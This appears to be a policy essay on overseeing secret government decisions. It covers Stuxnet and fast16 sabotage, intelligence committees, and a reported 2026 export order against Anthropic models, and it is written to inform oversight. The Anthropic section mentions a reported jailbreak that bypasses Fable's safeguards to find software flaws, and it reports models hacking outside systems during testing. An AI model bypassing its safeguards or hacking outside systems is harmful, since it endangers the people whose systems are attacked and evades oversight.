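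Whether Stuxnet succeeded depends on what the attackers wanted. If they meant to destroy every centrifuge, they failed, as Albright and colleagues pointed out, but if they wanted limited damage that stayed hidden, they may have succeeded for a while. The attack may also have persuaded Israel not to bomb Natanz, or made time for the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment, but neither effect can be tested. By April 2025, Iran was closer to a bomb than it had been a year earlier, according to *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2025). Two months later Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, so any delay Stuxnet caused postponed the use of force but did not prevent it.

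### Who knew, and who could object

It is not publicly known which members of Congress heard about Stuxnet, or when. The nearest thing to evidence is a 2008 New Yorker article in which Seymour Hersh reported that congressional leaders had agreed late in 2007 to fund covert action against Iran, for which Bush sought up to $400 million. A source told Hersh that the presidential finding behind it was aimed partly at Iran's nuclear ambitions, but Hersh didn't mention malware. If that finding covered Stuxnet, its date would matter, because the law requires a finding before the operation and an agent reportedly installed the code in autumn 2007. It is also possible that an earlier finding covered Stuxnet, or that officials treated the work as military.

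Stuxnet's secrecy ended in June 2010, when a small security company in Belarus found the malware on computers that had nothing to do with Natanz. Researchers around the world then analyzed it. Popular Science, following Sanger, attributes the escape to a programming error. But Albright and colleagues note that the code had to spread between machines to have a good chance of reaching one whose user would carry it into Natanz, so some spread was part of the design.

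Symantec, which analysed the code, counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. Cybersecurity Help's *Dutch engineer planted billion-dollar Stuxnet malware at Iran nuclear site* gives "hundreds of thousands" without explaining the figure. The destructive part of the code needed particular equipment, so most owners suffered little, although Zetter reports that the code crashed some machines outside Natanz. Those owners had no way to complain, because no government had admitted responsibility.

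Technical analysis pointed to Natanz within months, but the public learned about the presidents' decisions only from Sanger's articles and book in June 2012. Several senators promptly demanded an investigation, and Attorney General Eric Holder assigned two prosecutors to the leaks. One of them, Rod Rosenstein, eventually charged General James Cartwright.

Cartwright had led Strategic Command, which then oversaw military hacking, and was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2011. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty* (2016), he disclosed classified information, some of it Top Secret, to two reporters between January and June 2012. He pleaded guilty only to lying to the FBI about the disclosures. The charge, in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. James E. Cartwright* (2016), names Sanger's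 book but does not mention Stuxnet, and refers to the nation in the other reporter's story as "Country 1".

The choice of charge was probably deliberate. Engadget's *Obama pardons Stuxnet leak source* (2017) cites a Washington Post report that the investigation had stalled when officials realised they might have to confirm details of the malware to get a conviction. The United States was negotiating the nuclear agreement with Iran at the time. The operation's secrecy therefore partly protected a man accused of breaching it.

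Cartwright faced up to five years in prison. Obama pardoned him on 17 January 2017, the day set for his sentencing. The US Department of Justice's *Executive Grant of Clemency* extends the pardon to every offence arising from the facts in the case, which rules out a later charge for the disclosures. Cartwright's warrant cites no recommendation from the department, unlike a separate warrant signed that day, which pardoned dozens of other people and cited a recommendation for each.

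*Obama's Pardon of Gen. James Cartwright Is a New Twist* (Maass, 2017) quotes a defence lawyer who saw "completely unequal treatment" in the government's handling of leakers. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, had gone to prison after giving a reporter a colleague's name. The complaint is a good one, but a larger problem for anyone checking the operation itself is that the only known prosecution to come out of Stuxnet was about who had talked. No public proceeding has asked whether the presidents' decisions were lawful, whether they worked, or who should pay for the infected computers.

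### The Dutch recruit

The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in January 2024 that the man who brought the code into Natanz was Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working in Dubai who had been recruited by the AIVD, the Dutch civilian intelligence service. The paper investigated for two years and spoke to dozens of people, including nineteen from the AIVD and its military counterpart, according to DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). Van Sabben could not respond because he had died in a motorcycle crash near his Dubai home about two years after the operation. The same newspaper had identified the courier as an Iranian engineer in 2019, which is a reason for some caution about the new account.

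The paper found that the Dutch government had not known. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) adds that neither van Sabben nor the AIVD reportedly knew the details of the operation or the nature of the code. If so, the Americans and Israelis used a small ally's agent for sabotage without properly telling the ally.

Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral researcher quoted by Erasmus School of Law, disputes the idea that the Dutch services acted on their own. He says that under Dutch law one would expect a minister to have approved anything so risky, and that a confidential parliamentary committee could have been told. He thinks it highly unlikely that the service's leaders kept the sabotage from ministers if they knew about it, and if they didn't know, they had nothing to pass on.

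His second possibility clears the Dutch service but is worse for oversight. The service could have followed every Dutch rule and still exposed Dutch citizens to the risk of Iranian retaliation for an operation that no Dutch official had weighed, because the permission rules depend on the service knowing what it is asking permission for. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, raised this problem in Tweede Kamer (2024), asking whether the services relied too much on foreign partners who did not tell them crucial details. Others asked in Tweede Kamer (2024) when the CIA and the Israeli service Mossad had approached the AIVD, and when ministers had heard. The interior minister, Hugo de Jonge, replied on 26 January, seventeen years after the events in question.

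### An earlier attack on calculations

SentinelOne's forensic report *fast16* (2026) revealed a quieter kind of sabotage from the same period. The malware, built in 2005, altered the results of high-precision engineering and physics software. It was designed to spread across a facility so that an engineer who repeated a calculation on another computer there would get the same wrong answer. A check on a separate system would have exposed it.

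Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified simulations of nuclear weapon explosions as the malware's target. It left other uses of the same programs alone. It was also built to stay inside the target's network, and as far as anyone knows it did, which may be why it went unnoticed for so long. The nuclear expert David Albright told Zetter that the evidence points to Iran, though he could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. He thinks the engineers would have wasted time trying to fix designs that might have been sound.

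A list of driver names among hacking tools stolen from the NSA includes fast16, with a note to operators that there was nothing to see. This suggests, but does not prove, that the NSA or an ally made fast16. Researchers found a sample in 2019 but, according to Zetter, could not decipher it until they used AI years later. Governments may be wrong to assume that old sabotage code will stay obscure.

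For AI, fast16 is in one way a closer precedent than Stuxnet, because training a model is itself an enormous calculation. But training is more forgiving than a weapons simulation because it uses fairly imprecise arithmetic and tolerates a good deal of random error. Engineers can also test the resulting model directly, whereas Iran could not check its simulations against a nuclear explosion.

### A centrifuge hall and an AI data centre

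Inspectors visited Natanz and published how many cascades were running, but the attackers still needed details that the IAEA lacked, such as which equipment controlled the motors. The hall was also a fairly stable target, built to do one thing for years. Nobody inspects a foreign AI company's data centre, and the company's engineers change their software constantly. The makers of fast16 adapted it to as many as ten versions of the simulation programs, which suggests they received fresh intelligence over years. An operation against an AI company might need such updates every week.

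Sabotaged AI training would usually be easier to repair too. In 2021, a blackout hit Natanz in what was widely reported as Israeli sabotage. Power was quick to restore, but Zetter explains in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that stopping centrifuges abruptly can wreck them. Iran then had to make new ones or smuggle in parts. AI companies save copies of a model throughout training, so a crashed run may set them back only days. Physical damage to advanced chips would set a Chinese company back further, since American export controls limit replacements. Hidden damage to the model could also last if nobody noticed it until every saved copy contained it.

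Stuxnet's spread was mostly a nuisance to bystanders because few of them owned the equipment it targeted. AI data centres often serve outside customers, so an attack on one might also disrupt a hospital or bank that runs its programs there. Companies in rival countries build on much of the same freely shared software. An attack that spread through that software could damage the attacker's own AI industry, so planners would have a strong reason to confine the code to one network, as the makers of fast16 did. Someone would then have to carry the code into that network, which again raises the question of which government knows what the courier is carrying.

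The press took about two years after Stuxnet's discovery to report who had ordered it, and the decisive evidence came from people inside the US government. Iranian officials had blamed "Westerners" long before. China would probably also assign blame without proof if a leading Chinese company's training run failed mysteriously, because so few states would have both the motive and the skill to sabotage it. It might then retaliate for what was actually an ordinary engineering mistake. Iran in 2010 had limited means of striking back at the United States, so sabotaging its program was less risky than sabotaging China's would be.

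The hardest part would be measuring success. Scholars with years of public inspection data still disagree about whether Stuxnet delayed Iran by two years or hardly at all, and Symantec could not establish how fast16's victims reacted. If the target were an AI company, the only evidence might be secret intelligence, probably gathered and interpreted by the agencies that carried out the sabotage. They could compare the company's next model with the one they had expected, but it might be disappointing for reasons unrelated to the sabotage. An inspector should therefore ask for any predictions officials wrote down before the operation, including how long a delay they promised the president and what evidence would have shown they were wrong.

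## Supervising secret AI decisions from a legislature

An inspector needs the right to ask what officials predicted before a sabotage operation or how the NSA tested a model. Outside the executive branch, members of Congress's two intelligence committees have the broadest right to ask such questions, and they use it almost entirely in private.

### How the committees work

Until the 1970s, Congress had no permanent intelligence committee. A few senior members of other committees dealt with the CIA, often informally, and asked it few questions. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate investigation led by Frank Church found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and opened Americans' letters, and that the NSA had collected copies of Americans' international telegrams. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

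The committees' main routine power is the annual intelligence authorization bill, which sets what the agencies may spend and adds new rules for them. For 2027 the administration requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence. Most of the detail is in a classified schedule that has the force of law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). But the intelligence committees only authorize spending, while the appropriations committees provide the money, mostly through a defense bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* puts at nearly $1.1 trillion. An agency in conflict with one set of committees can therefore appeal to the other.

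The House committee usually writes and debates most of its bill behind closed doors, as Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) notes. Each committee has a few dozen cleared staff who can attend ordinary hearings, but members normally have to leave any notes in the secure rooms. For the most restricted briefings, leaders have often had to come alone, take no notes and discuss the matter with no one afterwards.

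In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the NSA's warrantless collection of Americans' communications, which he could not discuss with staff or lawyers. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney, he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting them. He put a copy of the letter in the committee's safe. The public learned of the programme from The New York Times more than two years later. A senator briefed on chip counts and training runs under the same restrictions would be equally unable to evaluate them.

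The majority can also limit what other members discuss in committee meetings. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden filed two amendments to the classified part of the bill, both concerning intelligence activities that troubled him. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that the amendments had missed the deadline, and the Republicans upheld his ruling 9–8. Wyden wrote that he had filed them five days before the meeting and could not recall such a refusal in more than 25 years on the committee. Cotton may have been right about the deadline, but Wyden cannot say publicly what the activities were, so voters cannot judge whether the amendments deserved an exception.

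### Patrols and alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of supervision in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to spot violations and complain, and step in when they receive a complaint. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols use up time on decisions that nobody minds, while acting on a complaint wins the gratitude of voters. On this account, what looked like neglect of oversight was often a preference for fire alarms.

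Alarms work for some AI decisions because the people affected know to complain. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June 2026, the company and its customers knew at once that they had been affected. But if the NSA sets its hacking threshold too high and a dangerous model escapes review, criminals could use the model to attack a hospital whose patients would not know that the threshold existed. A Chinese company whose progress American analysts have overestimated will not complain to Congress either. A legislature will not learn of decisions like these by waiting for complaints, so it has to patrol.

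According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, House Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request is sensible, but it covers what companies' models do, so it would not reveal a mistake at the NSA.

Newspapers often alert legislators to secret matters. On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, head of the AI chip company Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Gang of Eight received a briefing about two weeks later. Representative Jim Himes, who attended, said in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that the secretary of state had circulated a memo about the suspicion in March or April. If this was the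 group's first briefing on the matter, it came more than six months after senior officials learned of the suspicion.

Himes also told viewers that he didn't think the government knew whether she was a spy, and that she might not have realised she was working for China. This was useful because he had heard the secret evidence and could tell the public how uncertain it was without revealing any of it.

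### How well the committees have done

The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" in its 2004 report. It recommended either one joint committee or a single committee in each chamber with power over both authorising and appropriating. Congress soon created the post of director of national intelligence, as the commission had also proposed, but members were less willing to give up their own committees' powers and left appropriations with the existing committees.

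Amy Zegart, a political scientist, has studied why such reforms stall. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she counted 340 recommendations for improving intelligence that official and independent studies had made in the decade before the September 11 attacks. The government had fully carried out only 35. *Eyes on Spies* (2011) attributes weak oversight mainly to electoral incentives. Intelligence brings few jobs or lobbyists to a member's district, and members can't boast about doing the work well. Committee term limits also removed members just as they were learning the subject.

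Legislators now have a strong reason to be seen dealing with AI. Lau and colleagues cite a November 2026 exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. On Zegart's account, though, legislators will focus on the parts of the subject that voters can see, such as data centres and jobs, and neglect secret ones, such as an estimate of Chinese progress.

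The committees have sometimes done excellent work, though usually late. In July 2004, sixteen months after the invasion of Iraq, the Senate committee published a unanimous report on the 2002 estimate of the country's weapons. Its staff had compared the estimate with the underlying intelligence and found that most of the major judgments were overstated or unsupported. This is the best precedent for checking an AI estimate.

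The committee's study of the CIA's secret detention programme, in which officers used waterboarding and other harsh methods on terrorism suspects, was its most ambitious patrol. Even this study began with an alarm, a 2007 newspaper report that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Staff read more than six million pages of CIA records. In the committee's summary, released in December 2014, they concluded that the harsh methods had not been an effective way of obtaining intelligence, and that the CIA had repeatedly misinformed the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed the first conclusion. They also objected that the staff had interviewed no CIA officers, an omission due partly to a criminal investigation under way at the time. Most committee members had learned of the programme only in September 2006, hours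 before President Bush announced it.

The staff had to work in a building the CIA provided, on computers it had set up. On those computers they found an internal CIA review that supported some of their conclusions, and they took part of it to the Senate. CIA employees, who believed the staff should never have had the review, searched the committee's side of the network. The agency's acting general counsel, whose name appeared many times in the study, asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime.

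In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and that the accusation against the staff rested on inaccurate information. The CIA director, John Brennan, apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a board that Brennan appointed cleared the five employees. Legislators who check an NSA test on the NSA's own computers would depend on the agency in the same way. They would have even more reason to use the agency's computers, because running a frontier model takes expensive hardware.

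### Which committee can question the DNI about AI

The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks that Trump set in Executive Order 14409, with the officials responsible and any due dates. None is a report to Congress. The Associated Press reports that the Super Intelligence Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* gives a second-hand description of the force's charter, under which it is to recommend improvements under existing law. The administration can extend the force beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to an agency.

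The Senate confirmed Clayton as DNI in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). In October, Trump made him AI czar, a job that did not require Senate confirmation. Clayton has no background in the technology industry, which mattered more for the second job than for the one senators considered.

In his first job, as DNI, Clayton answers to the intelligence committees and must by law keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. But telling Anthropic to help repair other people's websites, as he says the government did in the visa case, is hardly an intelligence activity, so he could argue that the duty doesn't cover it. The commerce committees handle technology companies but do not normally supervise the DNI, and few of their staff can see intelligence. The House Oversight Committee can investigate almost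 any part of the government. All these committees can issue subpoenas, but Clayton could claim that his advice to the president is privileged, and courts can take years to settle such claims.

The intelligence committees are therefore best placed to ask what he knows about China, and the commerce committees to ask what he tells American companies. The most important question is whether one influences the other, for example whether he plays down a Chinese delay because he wants American companies to move faster. An intelligence committee and a commerce committee would have to hold a joint closed hearing to ask it properly.

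Democratic Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, and his fellow Democrat Chris Van Hollen preferred a joint one, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic leaders of House committees lobbied against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions, much as members had resisted the 9/11 Commission's proposal.

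Democrats will control both chambers, and the power to subpoena, from 3 January 2027. The hearings that Congress has announced since October 2026 mostly concern companies:

- Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, report that three House committees, including Intelligence, scheduled a private interview with Huang for 1 December.
- Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that Democrats signalled investigations of AI companies whose models had hacked outside systems during testing. Republicans complained that officials were not enforcing existing laws.
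- The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announced an open hearing on frontier AI for 10 December with four witnesses, none of them a serving government official.

The intelligence committees may have questioned the NSA director behind closed doors in the same weeks. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) objects to closed sessions in general. It cites the nine private forums that Senator Chuck Schumer held with technology executives and others in 2023, from which the Senate released no comprehensive record, and argues that the secrecy helped to stall legislation. The objection is strong for the rules of the NSA's process, such as who signs a designation and how a developer can object. It is weaker for test results, which a committee could discuss in a closed session on the same day as an open hearing.

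### The AI clauses in the 2027 bills

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its 2027 bill 14 to 3 in May. Several clauses would help someone check an AI decision.

| Subject | What the Senate bill would require | Who would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic standards | Agencies follow the rules of Directive 203 as a matter of law | Nobody automatically |
| Chip and model exports | The DNI analyses the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses AI exports | President and intelligence committees |
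| New uses of AI | The DNI describes novel uses before agencies deploy them | Intelligence committees |
| Software flaws | The NSA director evaluates whether the process for handling newly found flaws copes with AI | Congress |
| Accidental escalation | An intelligence research agency studies how the agencies' own AI could worsen a crisis | Intelligence committees |

The clause on analytic standards may matter most, because a DNI can rewrite a directive alone but would need Congress to change a statute. The clause on software flaws bears on the conflict between the NSA's testers, who should report a flaw, and its spies, who might want to use it. Another clause would deny the DNI any police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. It would limit Clayton's ability to act as a "cop on the beat", though officials might reply that he does so as head of the task force rather than as DNI.

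The committee's summary of its eleven AI sections includes no requirement that the NSA director tell Congress which models he has designated, where he set the threshold or how often developers disagreed. A yearly classified list would give Congress this information and take little work to prepare.

The House committee's version would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law, expand its role, and spend much more on frontier models for spying and hacking missions (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). It would also forbid agencies to conceal financial information from the committees. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to go further and make the NSA's reviews compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that their American AI Security Act would generally require a developer to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, unless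 the government missed its deadline. The House sent the bill to its intelligence committee and to Energy and Commerce, so the intelligence committee will have a good claim to supervise the reviews if the bill passes.

The House's annual defense bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate version would restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives. Restricting travel is an easy way to punish a late report. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz argue in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Congress should use the two bills to make NSPM-11's accountability rules permanent. Lawmakers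 were still proposing additions to the defense bill in late November.

### Britain's committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Its nine members come from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament approves them. The committee examines the agencies' spending but does not authorise it. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from the committee, which can normally examine an operation only once it is over.

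The prime minister also sees the committee's reports first and can require cuts. Boris Johnson received its report on Russia in October 2019, and the public saw it in July 2020, after a general election. In 2018 the ISC ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government denied it access to officers it wanted to question. The committee does mark cuts in its reports with asterisks, so readers can see where something is missing. An agency publishing a summary of an AI test could easily mark its cuts the same way.

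The ISC's remit does not clearly cover Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Outside the three agencies, a memorandum agreed with the prime minister sets the committee's powers. In 2025 the memorandum listed parts of the Cabinet Office, Home Office and Ministry of Defence, but not the institute. The committee has long asked for a wider remit over security work in other departments, and ministers have replied that the ordinary select committees can cover it. But those committees have no routine access to secret material. If GCHQ helped the institute with a classified test, the ISC could question GCHQ and the Commons science committee could question the institute, but neither would probably see all the results.

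### What a committee would need to check an AI assessment

A committee first needs staff who could have worked on the assessment. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. GAO employs technologists, but a 2011 intelligence directive generally keeps intelligence analysis out of its audits. Congress could change this by statute. The Senate committee already favours giving leading AI researchers faster clearances or "one-time read-ins" (access to a single secret matter) so they can help the government spot foreign threats. A one-time read-in would also let a senator bring a researcher of her choice to one hearing.

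Those staff need the raw data, because a summary can hide how weak a result is. Suppose the NSA reports that a model solved 55 per cent of its hacking tasks, and the threshold is 50. If there were 40 tasks, the usual margin of error would put the model's true success rate between about 40 and 70 per cent. With 400 tasks, the range would narrow to between about 50 and 60. A committee that saw only "55 per cent, above threshold" could not tell how certain the result was. It should also ask how many attempts the model had at each task, since extra attempts raise the score.

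Dissents are easier to obtain if the committee asks for them specifically. It should request the full estimate with its footnotes, any earlier draft with a different probability, and any separate paper by an agency that refused to sign. Legislators can also order new work. In his comments on the Senate bill, Senator Michael Bennet noted that Congress has the authority to direct the agencies to produce intelligence for its oversight. He also wants to know why senior officials apparently favoured more optimistic Israeli assessments over American ones before the 2026 war with Iran.

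Finally, the committee needs a test that the agency under review does not control. For an American model this is fairly simple. A cleared team at an Energy Department laboratory could write its own hacking tasks, run the model and record the score before seeing the NSA's score. The Senate bill would open an NSA facility to outside researchers for work that includes testing models before release. That would help research, but after the dispute over the detention study, a committee should prefer tests on computers that the NSA does not run.

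A congressional committee could test the methods analysts use to assess secret Chinese models, which nobody in Washington can test directly. With an American company's consent, the committee could give a team of analysts the same kinds of evidence about it that they have about Chinese laboratories, such as satellite pictures, chip purchases and job adverts, and ask them to estimate how much of the company's AI research its models can do. The company would then show the committee the true figure in a closed session. If the estimate put the company two years ahead of or behind its actual progress, the committee would have good reason to distrust a confident date for a Chinese laboratory.

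## Challenging a secret decision in court

Congress can question an agency about a decision, but a company harmed by the decision usually wants it reversed, which requires going to court. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how hard that is. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

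### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public earlier that week. Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but adds safeguards that block risky requests, especially about hacking.

- On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.
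- On 15 June senior Anthropic engineers were due at the department for talks, Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters.
- On 16 June Bloomberg published the letter, which the department had sent in confidence.
- On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and asked for answers by 26 June.
- On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable, sued the government, according to The Next Web (2026).
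- Later that week officials let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.
- On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, and on 1 July the company began restoring access. The order had lasted eighteen days.

### What each side said

Lutnick's letter gave legal grounds but few facts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two of these grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military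 intelligence*, but did not explain how those users would get the models or what they would do with them.

Officials told Anthropic more in conversation. According to the company, they believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that would let Fable look for software flaws. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reports that the administration feared jailbreaks. But only Anthropic claims that officials offered nothing beyond "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

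The government had a serious case. If Fable's safeguards failed, a user would have something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself had chosen not to release widely. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and a jailbreak that works on one kind of request may soon work on others. Officials also had good reason to leave the technique out of their letter, which became public within four days.

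Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks it had seen produced harmless answers or minor findings. On 1 July Anthropic (2026) added that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws Fable had found in the reported test. It said even its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If so, the ban on foreigners using Fable kept little from them. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only the reported examples, not whatever else the technique might have unlocked, which may be what worried officials.

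The company had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set by statute. But it warned that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would practically stop across the industry, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

### Who supplied the evidence

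The public record does not show which agency supplied the evidence. At a House hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, whether the bureau had done its own analysis. Kessler said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI is therefore the most likely source, though Kessler was describing its general role. By then CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders could do little to check its work.

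Jayapal also asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House before Lutnick wrote his letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". It is also not publicly known whether an intelligence agency contributed, although judging what Chinese military intelligence might do with a model is normally an intelligence agency's job.

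Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy Departments have a say in ordinary export licences, but he said that a private letter informing one company of a new licence requirement does not need their formal approval.

### What Anthropic could have argued

A company harmed by a federal agency's decision would ordinarily sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency then has to give the court the record behind its decision, and a judge can set the decision aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. In 2018 Congress exempted most export control decisions, but not penalties, from the act's provisions on rule-making and judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821). So Anthropic could not have used the act to make the department produce its evidence about Fable.

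A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its legal powers, but judges rarely accept the argument about powers. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend trade restrictions on Changji Esquel, a textile company that the Commerce Department had linked to forced labour in Xinjiang. The court thought the company was unlikely to show that the department had clearly violated a specific command in the statute.

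Anthropic would have had a better argument than most. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but only if the company "releases" it. Fable's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's files. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Lutnick's order also applied equally to a Canadian schoolteacher, even though he relied in part on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries.

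The department's best reply would be that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay responds that the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the code from it. The argument is good but might still have lost, because the judge would have asked only whether the department's reading was plainly wrong.

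A missed procedure might have been easier to prove. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, the four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler's answer about private letters does not settle this, because Lutnick had also cited the act's section on emerging technologies.

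Anthropic could have obtained a formal hearing by breaking the order and contesting the penalty. But wilful violations of the export laws carry up to twenty years in prison, so few executives would try it.

Legion asked the court to cancel the order, and a week later Lutnick withdrew it. Judges usually dismiss a case when there is nothing left to undo, although they sometimes make an exception for short-lived actions that are likely to recur. Officials can therefore often avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order, and still issue another later. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process.

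Anthropic negotiated a settlement. It agreed to let federal officials test future models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove points out that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry that the government could shut off its products. The bargain may have been sensible for the company, but it left the public without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

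### When the evidence is classified

Suppose the department issues a similar order next year, Anthropic sues on constitutional grounds, and the main evidence is a classified NSA test. The government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

The Supreme Court set out the rules for withholding military secrets from a lawsuit in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilian engineers had died in 1948 when an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report, but the Air Force refused to hand it over. The Court ruled that the head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, but should not automatically insist on reading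 the document, even in private.

The justices never read the report. After the Air Force declassified it, the daughter of one of the engineers found a copy in 2000. It described poor maintenance and, on most readings, revealed little about the secret equipment. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, finding that the Air Force could reasonably have feared that the report would reveal something about how the bomber worked. The privilege may well be necessary, but in the case that established it, it kept evidence of the government's negligence from the plaintiffs.

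If the judge accepted the privilege, neither side could use the NSA test. Anthropic might be unable to prove that the test was flawed. The judge could also dismiss the case if it could not continue without the secret. An inspector would at least know which official claimed the privilege.

Alternatively, the government could show the test to the judge alone. This is better than having nobody outside the executive branch read it, but the judge would hear only the government's side. If officials reported that Fable had solved 55 per cent of the NSA's hacking tasks, the judge might be alarmed. But Anthropic's engineers would ask how a freely available Chinese model had done. If it had solved 54 per cent, the order would look pointless.

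Courts have sometimes avoided relying on classified evidence. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and based its ruling only on the public record, although the government had submitted classified material. In *Ralls* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. Anthropic could cite *Ralls* to demand more than a conversation, but probably not to see the NSA's classified results.

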